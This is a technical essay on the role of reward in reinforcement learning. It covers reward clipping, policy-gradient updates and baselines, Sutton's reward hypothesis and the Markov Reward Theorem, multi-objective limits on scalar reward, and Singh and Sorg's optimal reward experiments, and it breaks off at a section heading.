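# Reward in reinforcement learning: a learning signal or a measure of value

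## Reward, return, value function and goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided by numbers called rewards. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, a player earns 10 points for eating a pellet and between 200 and 1,600 for eating a ghost. Van Hasselt and Hessel reported in *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (2018) that an agent ate the pellets but left the ghosts alone when researchers limited its rewards to the range from −1 to +1.

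Researchers clip rewards, or limit their size, because scores differ so much between games that one learning algorithm with one set of settings struggles to cope with them all. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that clipping allows a single step size to work across many games, but leaves the agent unable to tell large rewards from small ones. In most of these games, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016), an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often instead of collecting a large total.

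### The formal setting

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) sets out in its current form. At each time step, the learner, or agent, takes an action a in some state s, receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a next state s′ that the environment draws from a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a). In Ms. Pac-Man, the state is the layout of the maze, pellets and ghosts, the action is a joystick direction, and the reward is the number of points just gained. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action.

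A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing its weights.

The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on. Most algorithms discount it, which means that they multiply a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a 200-point ghost ten steps further away than a pellet adds about 70 to the return, still seven times what the pellet adds. After clipping, the ghost adds 0.35 and the pellet adds 1. Discounting keeps the return finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Discounting also builds in the assumption that later rewards matter less. Other conventions add up rewards over a fixed number of steps or take the long-run average per step,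 and the choice of convention can change which policy is best.

A value function is a forecast of return. V(s) is the return the learner can expect if it follows its policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q(s, a) therefore equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Both functions depend on the policy. The same position in Ms. Pac-Man has a high value under a policy that plays well and a low value under one that runs into ghosts, even though the game offers the same points.

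### Four things that go by similar names

"Reward", "value", "goal" and "score" refer to different things for the agent trained on clipped rewards. People often use them as synonyms, which does little harm in a task as simple as winning at noughts and crosses. The agent's reward was +1 for a pellet and +1 for a ghost. Its value function forecast the discounted sum of those clipped rewards, so even a perfect forecast would not have predicted the game's points. The designers' goal was an agent that plays the game well and, more broadly, an algorithm that can learn many games without special tuning for each. They judged the finished agent by the game's own score, which counted the full points for each ghost.

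Much of this research separates training reward from final score by design. In *Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2019) trained some agents on clipped rewards and others on raw points. They then compared all the agents on one scale, set by the scores of a human player and a random player, without using the agents' total clipped rewards.

None of these numbers has to equal the worth of an outcome, meaning how good it is by the designer's own standard, regardless of the reward it earns. A game's points may come close. For a household robot or a system that writes software, designers have to construct the reward themselves, and an error in it is easy to miss because the learner will still get better at earning that reward.

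### The policy-gradient update

Many current systems, most language models among them, learn by policy gradients. The learner acts for a while according to its present policy, choosing at random among actions with the probabilities that the policy gives them. For each action the training program then computes an advantage: the return that followed, minus the return that the value function had forecast for that state. Finally it changes the policy's weights θ by

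α × advantage × ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the learning rate, or step size, and the last factor is the direction in which a small change of the weights most increases the (logarithm of the) probability of the action taken. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction and makes the action more likely next time. A negative advantage moves them the opposite way, and the size of the advantage sets the size of the move.

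Reward enters this formula only through the advantage. A reward of 1,600 that the value function fully predicted does not change the policy, while a reward of 3 when the prediction was 1 makes the action that led to it more likely.

In a minimal example, an agent in a single state chooses left for a reward of 4 or right for a reward of 6, and then the episode ends. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, both actions are equally likely and the expected return is 5. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p after going right and −p after going left, which at θ = 0 gives +0.5 and −0.5. The learning rate is 0.1.

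If the learner goes right, the advantage is 6 − 5 = +1 and θ changes by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05. If it goes left, the advantage is 4 − 5 = −1 and θ changes by 0.1 × (−1) × (−0.5), which is again +0.05. Either way, the probability of going right rises from 50% to 51.2%. With repetition, that probability approaches 100%, the expected return rises from 5 towards 6, and the advantage of going right shrinks towards zero. By the end, the learner collects 6 every time, but θ no longer changes.

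### Baselines and scale

The forecast that the update subtracts is a baseline. Any number that does not depend on which action the learner took can replace it. The table shows the same update, at θ = 0 and with the same learning rate, under several baselines and then with both rewards multiplied by 100.

| Rewards (left, right) | Baseline | Change in θ after going right | Change in θ after going left | Average change |
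|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | none | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| 4, 6 | 5 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 4, 6 | 1,000 | −49.70 | +49.80 | +0.05 |
| 400, 600 | 500 | +5.00 | +5.00 | +5.00 |

The average is the same in the first three rows because any baseline b contributes zero on average. Its average contribution is b times the sum over actions of π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s). That sum equals the gradient of the total probability of all actions, which is zero because the total is always 1.

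The baseline does change how much individual updates vary around their average. Without one, a learner that happens to go left becomes more likely to go left again (55%), because going left earns a reward of 4 and the update reinforces any action with a positive reward. The learner comes to favor going right only over many samples, because the updates toward going right are larger. With a baseline of 1,000, a single update changes θ so much that learning effectively stops. A good baseline makes each sample informative, which is why practitioners train a value function to supply it.

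It follows that the absolute level of reward carries no message for such a learner. Payoffs of 4 and 6 with a baseline of 5 produce the same training as payoffs of −1 and +1 with a baseline of 0, and a negative reward weakens an action only if the forecast was higher still. (In tasks of many steps the baseline comes off the return. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a different operation, and it can change the best policy, for instance by making it pay to prolong the game.)

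Multiplying rewards by a constant has a different effect. In the last row of the table, every update is a hundred times larger, as if the learning rate had been 10 instead of 0.1, and one update raises the probability of going right from 50% to 99.3%. Right is still the better action, but a single reward can now change the learner's behavior too much. Suppose that rewards are noisy and going left once happens to give a reward of 7. In the original units, this lowers the probability of going right from 50% to 47.5%. In the multiplied units, the same reward lowers it to about 1 in 22,000, so the learner almost never tries the better action again and has almost no chance to correct the error.

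Hessel and colleagues point to the same dependence in full-sized systems, where updates to both the policy and the value function grow in proportion to the scale of returns. Scaling up the reward is exactly equivalent to raising the learning rate only for plain gradient steps. Some optimisers divide each gradient by its recent size, which undoes much of the effect. If the training objective contains other terms, such as a bonus for varied behaviour, a larger reward also counts for more relative to them, which changes what the learner is optimising.

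### Value-based learners and planners

Q-learning does without an explicit policy. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state, in a table or a neural network, and after each step corrects the estimate for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learner mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. In the two-action example there is no next state, so the maximum term is zero. With estimates that start at 0 and α = 0.1, the estimate for right is 0.6 after one try and 1.14 after two, and it gradually approaches 6, while the estimate for left approaches 4. DQN, the Atari-playing system whose designers clipped its rewards, is Q-learning with a deep network.

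The scale of rewards matters less when the estimates are stored in a table than when a network computes them. In a table, multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies every estimate by 100 and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that under ordinary gradient descent, the updates to a network's lower layers grow with the square of the targets' magnitude, so doubling the rewards quadruples those updates. Large updates can move the network into a region of high error, which is why clipping is appealing.

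A Q-learner stores values in units of reward, so its table contains entries such as "right: 6". The policy-gradient learner's θ only determines how often it goes right. At θ = 5 it goes right 99.3% of the time, whether the reward for going right is 6 or 600. Many policy-gradient systems also train a value network, but as an aid to training the policy. Hessel and colleagues note that in their agent the value predictions only reduce the variance of the updates, and that the finished agent selects actions without them.

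A planner uses a model of the environment that predicts the next state and the reward for any action it might take. It searches through possible courses of action and takes the one with the highest predicted total reward, so it literally takes an action because it predicts high reward. The designers may supply the model, as with the rules of chess, or the system may estimate it from experience. Belomestny and colleagues call methods that estimate a model "model-based" and contrast them with "model-free" methods such as Q-learning, which learn values or policies directly from experience.

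Changing the rewards shows how differently the three relate to reward. Suppose the reward for left is now 9. The planner goes left on its next move once its model contains the new figure. The Q-learner has to try left five times before its estimate rises from 4 to above 6. A policy-gradient learner that goes right 99% of the time has no estimate in its policy to revise. It samples left about once in a hundred attempts, and each sample makes left a little more probable.

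Real systems mix these methods. Game-playing programs, for example, combine a trained policy and value function with search. The training method also does not determine what a large network computes after training, since policy-gradient updates could in principle produce weights that carry out something like planning. The statement that a system "maximises reward" may therefore describe a computation the system performs, or only the direction in which training pushed it.

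### Language models and graders

A large language model is a policy as defined above. The state is the prompt together with the text produced so far, and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text. For reinforcement learning, they then sample answers to prompts and have a grader assign each answer a reward. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code or compares a result with the known solution, a second model trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, or a person. The reward usually arrives once, at the end, so every token in an answer shares the same return. Developers often take the baseline from other answers to the same prompt. For example, if two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem pass and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the passing answers have an advantage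 of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. The update then raises the probability of every token in the passing answers, including those in any mistaken steps. The reward normally goes to the training program, which uses it to change the model's weights, and does not appear in the text that the model reads.

Reward and goal are also separate when the reward depends on a program passing a grader's tests. The program can pass every test and still not do what the person who asked for it wanted.

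### Three views of what reward is

The dispute is over whether a reward measures how good an outcome is or merely helps to produce a learner that behaves well. On one view, reward specifies the goal, so designers should reward exactly what they want achieved and leave the learner to discover how. On a second view, reward is a tool for training a learner with limited time, data and computing power, which may come closer to the designers' goal when its reward differs from that goal. On a third view, reward is a reinforcer. It strengthens or weakens the behaviour that led to it, but this leaves open what, if anything, the trained system comes to pursue.

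## The view that reward states the goal

In the board game Go, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss leaves little doubt that the designers want the program to win. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) recall in *Reward is enough* that researchers once split the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective. AlphaZero, a program that learned from the win-or-loss reward alone, discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. On the view that reward states the goal, designers of any system should likewise reward only the outcome they want.

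### Two hypotheses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave this view its best-known form, the reward hypothesis, in 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* quotes it in full.

Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed a different hypothesis with a similar name, "reward is enough", which is about how abilities arise. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals, so in a rich environment one simple reward could produce perception, memory and social skill together. They suggest that even a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected might lead an agent to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help.

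Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Every goal might correspond to some reward even if no learning algorithm became intelligent by maximizing reward, and pebble collecting might produce intelligence even if some goals had no matching reward. The pebble example gives little support to the idea that reward measures value. If many different rewards would produce similar abilities, an agent's abilities are no evidence that its designers rewarded the right thing. The case for reward as a measure of value therefore depends on Sutton's hypothesis.

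The strength of that hypothesis depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is one particular way of behaving, the hypothesis is true but has almost no content. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a designer can give a reward of +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other. To write that reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that a reward that expresses a task should also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy.

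### Goals as preferences over histories

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the most complete defence of the hypothesis, defines a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. For any two histories, or any two gambles over histories, the relation specifies which is at least as good. This definition doesn't depend on the environment, though the environment limits which histories can occur. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it tends to produce are always at least as good as the other's.

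Four conditions on such preferences come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Having no view is not an option.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. Preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a toss of the same coin between B and C.
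- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if one can assign every outcome a number, its utility, so that better gambles have higher average utility. One can turn utility into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of its history. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

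To get one, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for a step t followed by the history A. The axiom requires that putting t in front of two histories multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, and that this factor be the same whichever two histories they are. Preferences contain no numbers, so the axiom uses gambles. The person must be indifferent between

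- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

When γ(t) = 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses, and the person does not mind which of the two histories the extra step delays.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility u, a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that the empty history has utility 0, better gambles have higher average utility, and for every step t and history h

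u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the return from the previous section, except that the discount may vary from step to step. A discount of 0 ends an episode, and a discount of 1 at every step gives the plain sum of the rewards.

The main step of the proof is to define r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t and apply the new axiom with A = h and B = the empty history. Writing the resulting indifference in utilities and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the equation above.

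For example, suppose a kitchen robot either washes a plate (W) or breaks one (B) at each step, and its designer's preferences satisfy the axioms. Doing nothing has utility 0. The designer uses one washed plate as the unit of utility, so r(W) = 1. The designer then answers some questions about gambles.

The designer is indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble with a 90% chance of a washed plate and a 10% chance of a broken one. So 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × r(B) = 0, and r(B) = −9. The designer is also indifferent between one washed plate for certain and a gamble with a two-in-three chance of two washed plates and a one-in-three chance of nothing. So two washed plates have utility 1.5. By the theorem, that utility equals 1 + γ(W) × 1, so γ(W) = 0.5. Suppose that a similar question about broken plates gives γ(B) = 0.5.

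These answers fix the value of every longer history:

| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| wash, break | 1 + 0.5 × (−9) = −3.5 |
| break, wash | −9 + 0.5 × 1 = −8.5 |
| wash, wash, break | 1 + 0.5 × (−3.5) = −0.75 |
| wash, wash, wash, break | 1 + 0.5 × (−0.75) = +0.625 |

The last row implies that the designer would rather have the robot wash three plates and break the fourth than do nothing. A designer who objects to this either answered a question wrongly or has preferences that break one of the axioms. One attraction of the view is that people can use a reward function to see what they have committed themselves to.

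The reward is unique only up to a positive scale factor. If a washed plate earns 1 and a broken one −9, multiplying both rewards by 10 leaves every comparison the same. Adding 10 to the original rewards changes the goal, because a broken plate would then earn +1 and breaking plates would beat doing nothing. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning until someone ties it to a preference. The scale does not affect the goal, but it greatly affected learning in the previous section's two-action example, and it causes a separate problem when one system trains on several tasks.

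Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds r and γ by sorting one- and two-step histories and searching for break-even probabilities. The work grows only slightly faster than the number of observation-action pairs, but a robot with a camera has far more pairs than any designer could compare.

### When the designer holds the preferences

The preferences discussed so far could be the agent's own, but usually a designer has the goal and another system does the learning. Bowling and colleagues call this case "objective goals". They define the designer's preferences over histories of what the designer observes, which may include things hidden from the agent. The theorem still holds when the designer computes the reward from those observations, applies the discount and passes the result to the agent.

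This version fits ordinary engineering better. The robot's designer can penalise a cracked plate that the designer sees but the robot's camera misses. Here the reward measures the designer's utilities instead of the agent's, and the theorem holds even if the agent has no preferences.

### Orderings that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a learner, Bob. Alice can define her task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. They prove that, for each kind of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

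One such task on a grid is "always move in the same direction". Alice accepts the policies of always moving left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal, every direction is an optimal move in every square, so a policy that moves at random is optimal too. A reward attached to single steps therefore cannot make only the four accepted policies optimal.

The failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient way to find a reward where one exists. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by how often the policy is expected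 to visit that pair, with later visits discounted. The requirement that a good policy have a higher value than a bad one is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and linear programming can either find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. Knowing the environment matters, however, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

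Bowling and colleagues give two replies. The first concerns counterexamples that rank one policy above another although the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so someone whose goal concerns what happens has no reason to rank them differently. This reply seems right. The second concerns tasks like "same direction", which break temporal γ-indifference because whether a move is good depends on earlier moves. If memory is added to the state so that it records the first direction, a reward of +1 for each move that matches it expresses the task. However, this makes the state larger, and a learner that does not observe the record will get different rewards for moves it cannot tell apart.

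Skalse and Abate describe tasks that memory does not help with, such as "always be able to return to the start". Whether an agent could have gone back depends on the environment, and the same history can occur in one environment where return was possible and in another where it was not. If people have such goals, some goals are not preferences over histories.

### Goods that resist comparison

Completeness is the axiom that philosophers are most likely to reject. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values, such as happiness and justice, that may have no common measure. Someone torn between two careers may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one career would settle the choice, but often it does not.

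Anyone who writes a reward function for such a choice still has to supply a number. A defender can say that a machine has to do something, so its designers must settle the trade-off. That is a fair point about engineering, but it gives up part of the hypothesis. The reward then records a decision the designers made because a reward function requires one, and someone reading the code could not distinguish it from a comparison the designers believed in.

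### Several objectives and one number

A self-driving car has to weigh travel time, energy and the safety of several groups of people. Silver and colleagues hold that a single number can represent weighted combinations of such objectives. In a reply titled *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree, but object that some reasonable trade-offs are not weighted sums.

Suppose that at each step an agent can give one unit of some good to either of two people, and the designer wants the worse-off person to have as much as possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of what each person receives, the best policy under unequal weights gives everything to one person, while equal weights score every division the same, including the most unequal. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that if a single Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then some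 weighted sum of those rewards reproduces it too. Apart from degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express maximising the smallest total, strict priorities, or maximising one quantity while keeping another above a threshold.

Bowling and colleagues use the axioms to explain why thresholds cause trouble. Suppose a delivery robot should earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use within budget. Route A earns 5 and is exactly on budget. Route B earns 10 but overspends by 1, so the designer prefers A. Staying in the depot earns 0 and saves 1. If a coin toss decides between a route and the depot, the robot earns 2.5 on average with A and 5 with B. Both tosses are within budget on average, so the designer now prefers the one with B. The independence axiom forbids that reversal. One can conclude that the threshold was a rough stand-in for the cost of energy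 rather than the real goal. That is plausible for a battery but less so for a legal limit on average emissions, where meeting the limit may itself be the goal.

Strict priorities break continuity instead. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that no gain justifies any chance of it, however small. No single number can represent that preference. They build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that, without continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers in which a later number counts only when all the earlier ones tie. Such a rule suits a designer who puts safety first, but it is extreme, because a reduction of one in a billion in the chance of an accident would outweigh any amount of useful work. Exact ties in risk are also rare outside small models. Most people who put safety first would probably accept a small enough risk for enough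 useful work, and a large finite penalty can express that.

Vamplew and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on unusual preferences. When the designers change the weights, an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once, while an agent that has received only the combined number has to learn again. This is a reason to keep the components separate during training, even where a weighted sum correctly expresses the goal.

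### Goals about the spread of returns

A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Much of this risk aversion is compatible with the theorem, because an outcome's utility need not equal the amount earned. If the designer rewards the agent at the end with the square root of its total, the sure 5 yields 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward on the original states can have the same effect, because the final reward depends on the running total.

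Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a quantity called "stock" to the state to track the rewards received so far. With this memory, agents can learn policies that protect against the worst outcomes or keep a total near a target, as a body regulates its temperature. Redesigning the reward on the enlarged state is enough for some of these goals, but others cannot be expressed as an expected sum of rewards and require a method that tracks the whole distribution of returns.

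People also have attitudes to risk that no utility function fits. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a sure million over a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people then choose a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from each option, so independence requires the same choice both times. Bowling and colleagues answer findings about human irrationality by separating people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. This accounts for mistakes, but not for people who understand the Allais problem and stand by both answers.

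### From a reward that exists to a reward in use

The theorem shows that a matching reward exists for preferences that satisfy the axioms, but not that a reward in actual use expresses anyone's goal. Conversely, every Markov reward with a discount between 0 and 1 defines some preferences that satisfy all five axioms. The clipped rewards in Ms. Pac-Man therefore define a coherent goal, in which a ghost is worth no more than a pellet, but the researchers who clipped them did not have that goal. Vamplew and colleagues make the related point that describing the squirrel's behaviour as maximising a "survival" reward does not help anyone who has to write that reward down.

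The theorem also does not imply that a policy trained on a reward has the goal that the reward expresses. It ranks policies, but does not include a learning algorithm, limits on data or computing power, or an account of what a trained network computes. Abel and colleagues state as an assumption that they ignore how reward affects the learning process. Silver and colleagues allow in a footnote that the reward inside an agent may differ from the design goal, as long as designers choose that reward to serve the goal.

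## The view that reward is a tool for a limited learner

Researchers trained a Ms. Pac-Man agent on clipped rewards but judged it by its game score. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats the choice of training reward as a general problem. It assumes a designer who knows how good each outcome would be and has a particular learner to work with. The designer should give that learner whichever reward function leads it to do best by the designer's standard, even if the rewards are very different from that standard.

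### The optimal reward problem

The standard is a fitness function F, a name borrowed from evolutionary biology. It assigns a score F(h) to the history h of a learner's whole life, including its clumsy early attempts. The designer also has a learner A with a fixed learning algorithm, a set R of reward functions to choose from, and a probability distribution P over the environments the learner may face. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in symbols:

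r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], with E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

To evaluate a candidate reward function r, the designer draws an environment E, runs the learner there for a whole lifetime with r as its reward, and scores that lifetime with F. The designer repeats this many times and averages the scores. The optimal reward function r* is the candidate with the highest average. The learner is updated only from r, and the designer uses F only to compare candidates.

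One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent directly for fitness, for example by giving 1 for every meal if fitness counts meals. If R contains this reward, r* does at least as well on average. Experiments are needed to find out whether any other reward does better, and by how much.

This view doesn't contradict Sutton's reward hypothesis. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Singh and Lewis, Sorg (2011) quotes the hypothesis to support using rewards at all, and also describes the designer's preferences with a reward function. Sorg objects only to using the same function to evaluate the agent and to guide its learning. On this view, a number that measures worth may well exist, but the learner may receive a different one.

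### Hungry and thirsty

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, in positions that vary between lives but stay fixed within each life. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Fitness rises by 1 for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking does not directly raise it.

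The agent is a Q-learner with a discount of 0.99 that sees its position, its hunger and its thirst. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst, with values between −1 and +1, and tested 3,240 reward functions. For each one they used the learning rate and the amount of random exploration that suited it best. The winner was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
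| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions, including this one, gave higher fitness than the best fitness-based reward throughout the agent's life. Singh and colleagues plot the gain without stating its size, but report that the difference is significant at p < 10⁻⁵. Every reward function that beat the fitness-based ones penalised thirst.

In the winning function, an agent that is thirsty as well as hungry loses an extra 0.04 per step, and fitness peaked sharply at that value. Even this small penalty, applied at every step with a discount of 0.99, adds up to 4, as much as eight meals at 0.5 each. With larger penalties, agents avoided thirst far more of the time but ate too little.

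The thirst penalty helps because it gives the agent feedback sooner. Under a fitness-based reward, the agent is rewarded for drinking only after it has walked back to the food and eaten. Q-learning passes that information back roughly one step per visit, so the agent needs many trips to learn that drinking is useful. With the penalty, the reward improves as soon as the agent drinks. The designer has built into the reward the fact that water helps, which is true in every environment, so the agent only has to learn where the water is.

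Negative rewards also help with exploration. The agent's Q-values start near zero, so if it gets a small negative reward on every step when it is hungry, the actions it has tried soon have lower Q-values than those it has not. A reward of 1 for meals and 0 for everything else doesn't encourage exploration in this way, which is probably why the agent did very badly with it.

The table would be strange as a statement of value, because it would make a meal worth twice as much if thirst returns while the agent is eating. That combination is rare, so the figure of 1.0 probably had little effect on fitness and is weak evidence of anyone's preferences.

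### Boxes

The second experiment replaces food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, there is no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it does in that time can raise its fitness.

The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and it ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best fitness-based reward only began to learn the connection between opening boxes and eating at that point. The better reward also led the agent to run back and forth between the boxes, which yields more food than waiting beside one. Psychologists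 would call opening empty boxes play, or intrinsically motivated behaviour, but the search that produced it scored reward functions only by how many times the agent ate.

### A reward that reverses the designer's preferences

In Sorg's clearest example, an agent can eat worms or use them as bait for fish. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1, so one fish is worth 25 worms. Eating worms is easy to learn, but fishing is harder because the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes ranging from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

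For lives of between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function made worms very rewarding and punished the agent for eating fish. The agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it, so the reward function discouraged fishing altogether. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward function rewarded fish and penalized worms, which kept the agent from being distracted by worms while it learned to fish. With a reward that kept the designer's own ranking, agents did not switch to fishing until lives reached about 40,000 steps.

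The designer's preferences were the same throughout. Anyone who inferred them from the reward for a life of 20,000 steps would conclude that the designer disliked fish. The switch also came later if the agent acted at random more often, since random actions made the agent more likely to eat the bait on the way. The best reward therefore depends on the settings of the learning algorithm as well as on what the designer wants.

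### What an unlimited learner would need

Sorg traces all such gains to limits on the agent, such as too little experience, too little computation or a poor model of its surroundings. If he is right, the gains should disappear when the limits do. His argument starts from the set of all possible rules for choosing actions from past observations, however much computing they require. The best of these rules achieves the highest expected return, by the designer's standard, that any agent could achieve. An agent that fully maximises the designer's own reward already follows such a rule, so no other reward can raise its expected return by that standard.

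Sorg also tested the claim by varying only how many steps ahead a planner could look, from 0 to 9. The planner searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. The alternative reward added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently. At depth 0 the planner acted at random whatever its reward, so the bonus made no difference. At depths 8 and 9 the designer's reward was sufficient, because the planner never needed to look more than 8 steps ahead. The bonus helped only at intermediate depths, where in some cases it improved performance by at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

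An unlimited learner would have to explore as well as possible from the first step, because a long time to learn is not enough. Given long enough in an unchanging environment, the hungry-thirsty agent would learn the best policy from a simple fitness-based reward, but the meals it missed while learning would still lower its fitness. An unlimited learner would also have to add up rewards as the designer does. The Q-learners discounted future rewards, while fitness counted meals without discounting, so even an agent that perfectly maximised its discounted reward could fall short of the highest possible fitness.

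Some limits remain however long the agent learns. In a version of the corridor task, the agent could not see a worm until it reached it, and its model of the world had no memory of where it had just looked. With the fitness-based reward it kept returning to places where it had once found food, and it ate 1.09 worms on average in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. With a bonus for actions not taken recently, the planner ate 408.7, as Singh and colleagues report. In Sorg's longer runs of the same task, the bonus brought the agent to about 65% of what it could have eaten with a proper memory. The reward made up for much of the defect, though not all of it. (Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, could not have had this lasting effect.)

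### Counting the cost of the search

Trying each of the 3,240 reward functions for one life of 75,000 steps takes 243 million steps. A designer could have used that computing power for a better learner instead. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore distinguish two claims. A reward function weakly mitigates an agent's limits if the agent does better with it than with the designer's own reward, however much computation it took to find. Strong mitigation requires the agent to do better on the same total computing budget, with the search included.

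To test the stronger claim, they built agents with two parts. One part plans actions, and the other adjusts the planner's reward as the agent acts, judging the results by the designer's reward. They compared these agents with ordinary planners that used all their computing time to look further ahead. On a small grid, the two-part agent did better when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary planner did better, and it played perfectly when looking 11 steps ahead.

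The result also held in the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions. At the setting that required the most computation, learning a reward nearly doubled the time per move, but the two-part agents still scored better against a fixed opponent when given equal computing time. This is better evidence of the idea's practical value than the grid-world results. Weak mitigation can also be useful if designers find a reward once and use it in many agents.

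### When the designer is the limited party

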